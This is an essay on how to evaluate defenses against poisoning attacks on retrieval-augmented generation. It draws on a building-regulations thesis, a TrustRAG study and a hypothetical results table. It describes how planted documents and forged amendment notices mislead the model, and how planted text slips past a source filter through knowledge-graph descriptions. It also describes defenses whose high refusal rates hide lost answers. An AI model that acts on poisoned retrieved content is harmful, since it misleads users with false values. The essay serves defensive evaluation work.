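A lost answer can be either a wrong answer or a refusal, and users may mind one much more than the other. A defense's refusal loses a correct answer only if plain RAG would have given one, and may be an improvement if plain RAG would have been wrong. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) makes a similar comparison for attacks meant to make a system refuse, counting an attack as successful only if the system answered the question before the attack. Including questions the system had already refused inflated the success rate on all three datasets.

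Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), shows how much refusals can contribute to a low attack success rate. Its system uses official guidance on UK building regulations to answer questions. It runs on LightRAG, which gives the model passages of text and entries from a knowledge graph. These entries are short descriptions of things and their relations that a language model wrote when it indexed the documents. Most of the 150 questions ask for a specific value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

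The defense has three layers, which can be switched on separately:

- The source filter ranks passages lower if their file isn't on an approved list.
- The graph check deletes relations that contradict a table of official values.
- The answer check uses a smaller model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence, and withholds the answer if it can't confirm one.

The experiment ran all eight combinations three times, with planted documents aimed at 72 of the questions.

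| Layers in use | Attack success | Refusals, targeted questions | Correct, targeted questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Source and answer | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
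| Graph and answer | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

The thesis calls the last column clean accuracy, although the collection did contain planted documents aimed at other questions.

Every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the targeted questions and lost 58 to 74 points of clean accuracy. With all three layers on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 16.7% of the targeted questions correctly, compared with 42.1% with no defense. Counting only the questions it answered would raise that 16.7% to 81.8% and make the defense look excellent. Evaluations should therefore count refusals as wrong answers when they measure accuracy, and report the refusal rate next to it.

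A better answer check might lead to fewer refusals. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. In the main batch, the model never found a contradiction, and the system withheld answers only because the model couldn't confirm them.

In a separate test with no planted documents, the source filter left accuracy unchanged. The lower confidence limit was a loss of 4.64 points, just inside the five-point margin that He had set in advance. (A variant that used the graph differently lost 32 points.) But every document in that test was on the approved list, so the filter gave them all the same trust score and had no unlisted documents to reject.

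### An amendment missing from the approved list

A second experiment tested the filter on a genuine document that wasn't on the approved list, using a 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions whose answers depend on it. With the amendment absent from the collection, the system answered three of the 20 correctly. When the amendment was in the collection but not on the approved list, the filter should have blocked it, but the system answered 17 correctly. With the amendment on the list, it answered 16.

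The filter hadn't kept the amendment from the model, so this result doesn't show that the filter does no harm to true updates. Sixteen of the questions involved wording found only in the amendment. When He captured the text that the model received with the amendment unlisted, that wording appeared in the knowledge graph's descriptions for 14 of the 16, and never in the retrieved passages. The filter blocks passages from unlisted files, but the graph's descriptions have no record of which document they came from.

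Planted text also got past the source filter through the graph descriptions. With the filter on and the answer check off, a few attacks still succeeded, and none of the resulting answers cited a planted passage. Blocking the graph descriptions as well would probably stop these attacks, but it might lower the score on the amendment questions to about three of 20, which is what the system scored without the amendment.

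The test is also small. Of the 16 questions the system answered correctly with the amendment on the list, it lost none when the amendment was off the list. If the true loss rate were r, the chance of seeing no losses in n questions would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. For 16 questions, that rate is 19% (17% by the exact formula), so even without the leak through the graph, a filter that lost one answer in six could have passed. Ruling out a loss rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 questions that plain RAG answers correctly, with no losses among them.

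### Prevented attacks and introduced ones

Gains and losses can cancel out in the attack success rate too. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, saved four answers to each question, one for each combination of planted passages or none and a defense or none. On HotpotQA with one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies from plain RAG and 60 of 100 from their adapted version of TrustRAG. The defense had removed it from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others (p = 1.0).

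Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the defended system named the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. They also used a language model to judge which replies endorsed the attacker's answer, and it found 35 such replies without the defense and 11 with it. The defense therefore worked fairly well, although it had seemed useless when they searched only for the attacker's words.

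The scoring rule in the building-regulations study can produce the opposite error. It counts an attack as successful only if the correct value is missing from the reply. In a small test with three forged amendment notices, all 18 replies presented the false value as the current rule. None counted as a successful attack, because the replies also mentioned the correct value, describing it as the old one.

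Dahal and Xiong also checked 200 questions per dataset with no planted passages. The judge marked each reply correct, incorrect or uncertain. It marked 147 of TrustRAG's replies uncertain on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions (NQ), compared with 80 and 66 for plain RAG. TrustRAG's replies were long, with a median of about 170 words, which may have made them harder to judge.

These counts still limit how many answers could have been lost. On HotpotQA, the judge marked 87 of plain RAG's replies correct. For those questions, it marked 20 of TrustRAG's replies correct and five incorrect, which leaves 62 uncertain. TrustRAG therefore lost between five and 67 of the 87 answers, or 6% to 77%. On NQ, it lost between four and 69 of 92, or 4% to 75%. A version of RobustRAG has a narrower range on NQ, from 18% to 39%.

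Even these limits depend on the judge's firm verdicts being right. In a blind check, the judge agreed with human reviewers on correctness in only 50 of the 68 cases where it gave a firm verdict. Dahal and Xiong say the effect on clean answers is unresolved and report these figures in an appendix. They also describe their defenses as adaptations of the published ones, so the results may not carry over to the original TrustRAG.

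### A reporting table

The table below reports results for a hypothetical defense in enough detail to show these problems. It covers 800 questions, grouped by what the model answers from memory, with five clean documents per question. The attack rows use the same questions with a forged update added to each. Arrows go from the plain RAG result to the defended system's result, and brackets give 95% intervals.

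| | Prior right | Prior outdated | Prior wrong in another way | Prior absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Clean accuracy | 92% → 96% | 90% → 64% | 90% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Refusals, no attack | 4 → 5 | 4 → 12 | 2 → 8 | 8 → 16 |
| Lost answers | 3 of 276 | 54 of 180 | 18 of 90 | 9 of 180 |
| Lost-answer rate | 1% (0.4–3%) | 30% (24–37%) | 20% (13–29%) | 5% (3–9%) |
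| Lost answers that were refusals | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Gained answers | 15 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Clean documents removed | 90 of 1,500 (6%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Questions that lost every supporting document | 6 | 38 | 12 | 7 |
| Attack success | 55% → 3% (2–6%) | 58% → 10% (7–15%) | 57% → 8% (4–15%) | 62% → 45% (38–52%) |
| Refusals under attack | 6 → 15 | 4 → 28 | 2 → 15 | 8 → 40 |

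The defense works very well when the model's memory is right. When that memory is outdated, the defense stops most attacks but also loses 30% (54) of the answers that plain RAG gets right, mostly by giving a wrong answer instead of refusing. It removed every supporting document for 38 questions in this group, so at least 16 of the losses happened with a supporting document still in the prompt, and a count of removed documents would have missed them.

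Overall, the defense removed 360 of 4,000 clean documents, a false-rejection rate of 9%. This rate has to be measured at the threshold the defense uses in operation, which 12 of the 21 evaluations surveyed by Kumar and Sahaym didn't report. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole questions, because a filter often removes several documents for the same question at once.

Forged updates in the attack rows should resemble the true ones, as in the matched pairs of reports about Vega and Hale.

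### Cost, judging and the mix of questions

Most evaluations already make nearly all the model calls that the table needs. For a defense like TrustRAG, which makes three model calls per question after its filter, the table needs about nine calls per question: one for the answer from memory, two for plain RAG and six for the defended system. That comes to about 7,200 calls for 800 questions. However, most evaluations publish only the averages. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with the model's answers to individual questions. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can compute paired tests and intervals from scores on individual questions. Finding facts that have changed and checking them by hand takes more work, which groups could share by publishing their test sets.

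Judging errors distort the rate of lost answers more than they distort average accuracy. Suppose both systems answer every question correctly, but the judge randomly marks 5% of correct replies as wrong. The defended system will then appear to have lost 5% of plain RAG's answers, the same rate as in the prior-absent column above. Rules for extracting answers can cause even larger errors. When Singh changed only the program that extracted the final answer from one model's replies to a set of math problems, measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

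*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for average accuracy. Human reviewers grade a sample of the replies to estimate q₁, the share of correct replies that the judge passes, and q₀, the share of incorrect replies that it fails. If the judge passes a share s of all replies, the corrected accuracy is

(s + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same q₀ and q₁ for two systems without justification. This matters here because defended systems often write longer replies. Suppose plain RAG and a defended system are both right 80% of the time, and the judge passes 10% of incorrect replies from either. If it passes 95% of plain RAG's short correct replies but only 80% of the defended system's long ones, the scores will be 78% and 66%, a 12-point difference between two equally accurate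 systems.

The most direct way to check lost answers is for people to read every pair in which exactly one system seems to be right, which means 107 of the 800 pairs in the invented example. He did something similar in the amendment test, reviewing 92 replies without knowing which version of the system had produced them, and the scores rose from 15 and 13 to the 17 and 16 given above. Some lost answers will also be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another run. In the building-regulations study, results for 8 of 72 questions changed between batches after a restart. Running plain RAG twice and counting the answers "lost" between the two runs would show how many losses to expect with no defense.

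A third objection is that nobody has agreed what mix of questions a test should contain, so any overall score is arbitrary. With the invented defense, the mix decides whether clean accuracy goes up or down:

| Share of questions in the four groups, in the table's order | Plain RAG | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 4%, 1%, 5% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| 40%, 35%, 5%, 20% | 90.8% | 82.1% |

The first mix might suit a general encyclopedia and the second a news service. An evaluation that reports each group separately doesn't have to choose a mix, because readers can weight the groups to match their own users' questions. In the first two groups alone, the defense gains four points where the model's memory is right and loses 26 where it is outdated, so it lowers clean accuracy once more than about 13% of those questions concern facts that have changed since training. A service could estimate that share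 from a sample of its own questions, but would have to update the estimate as the model ages.
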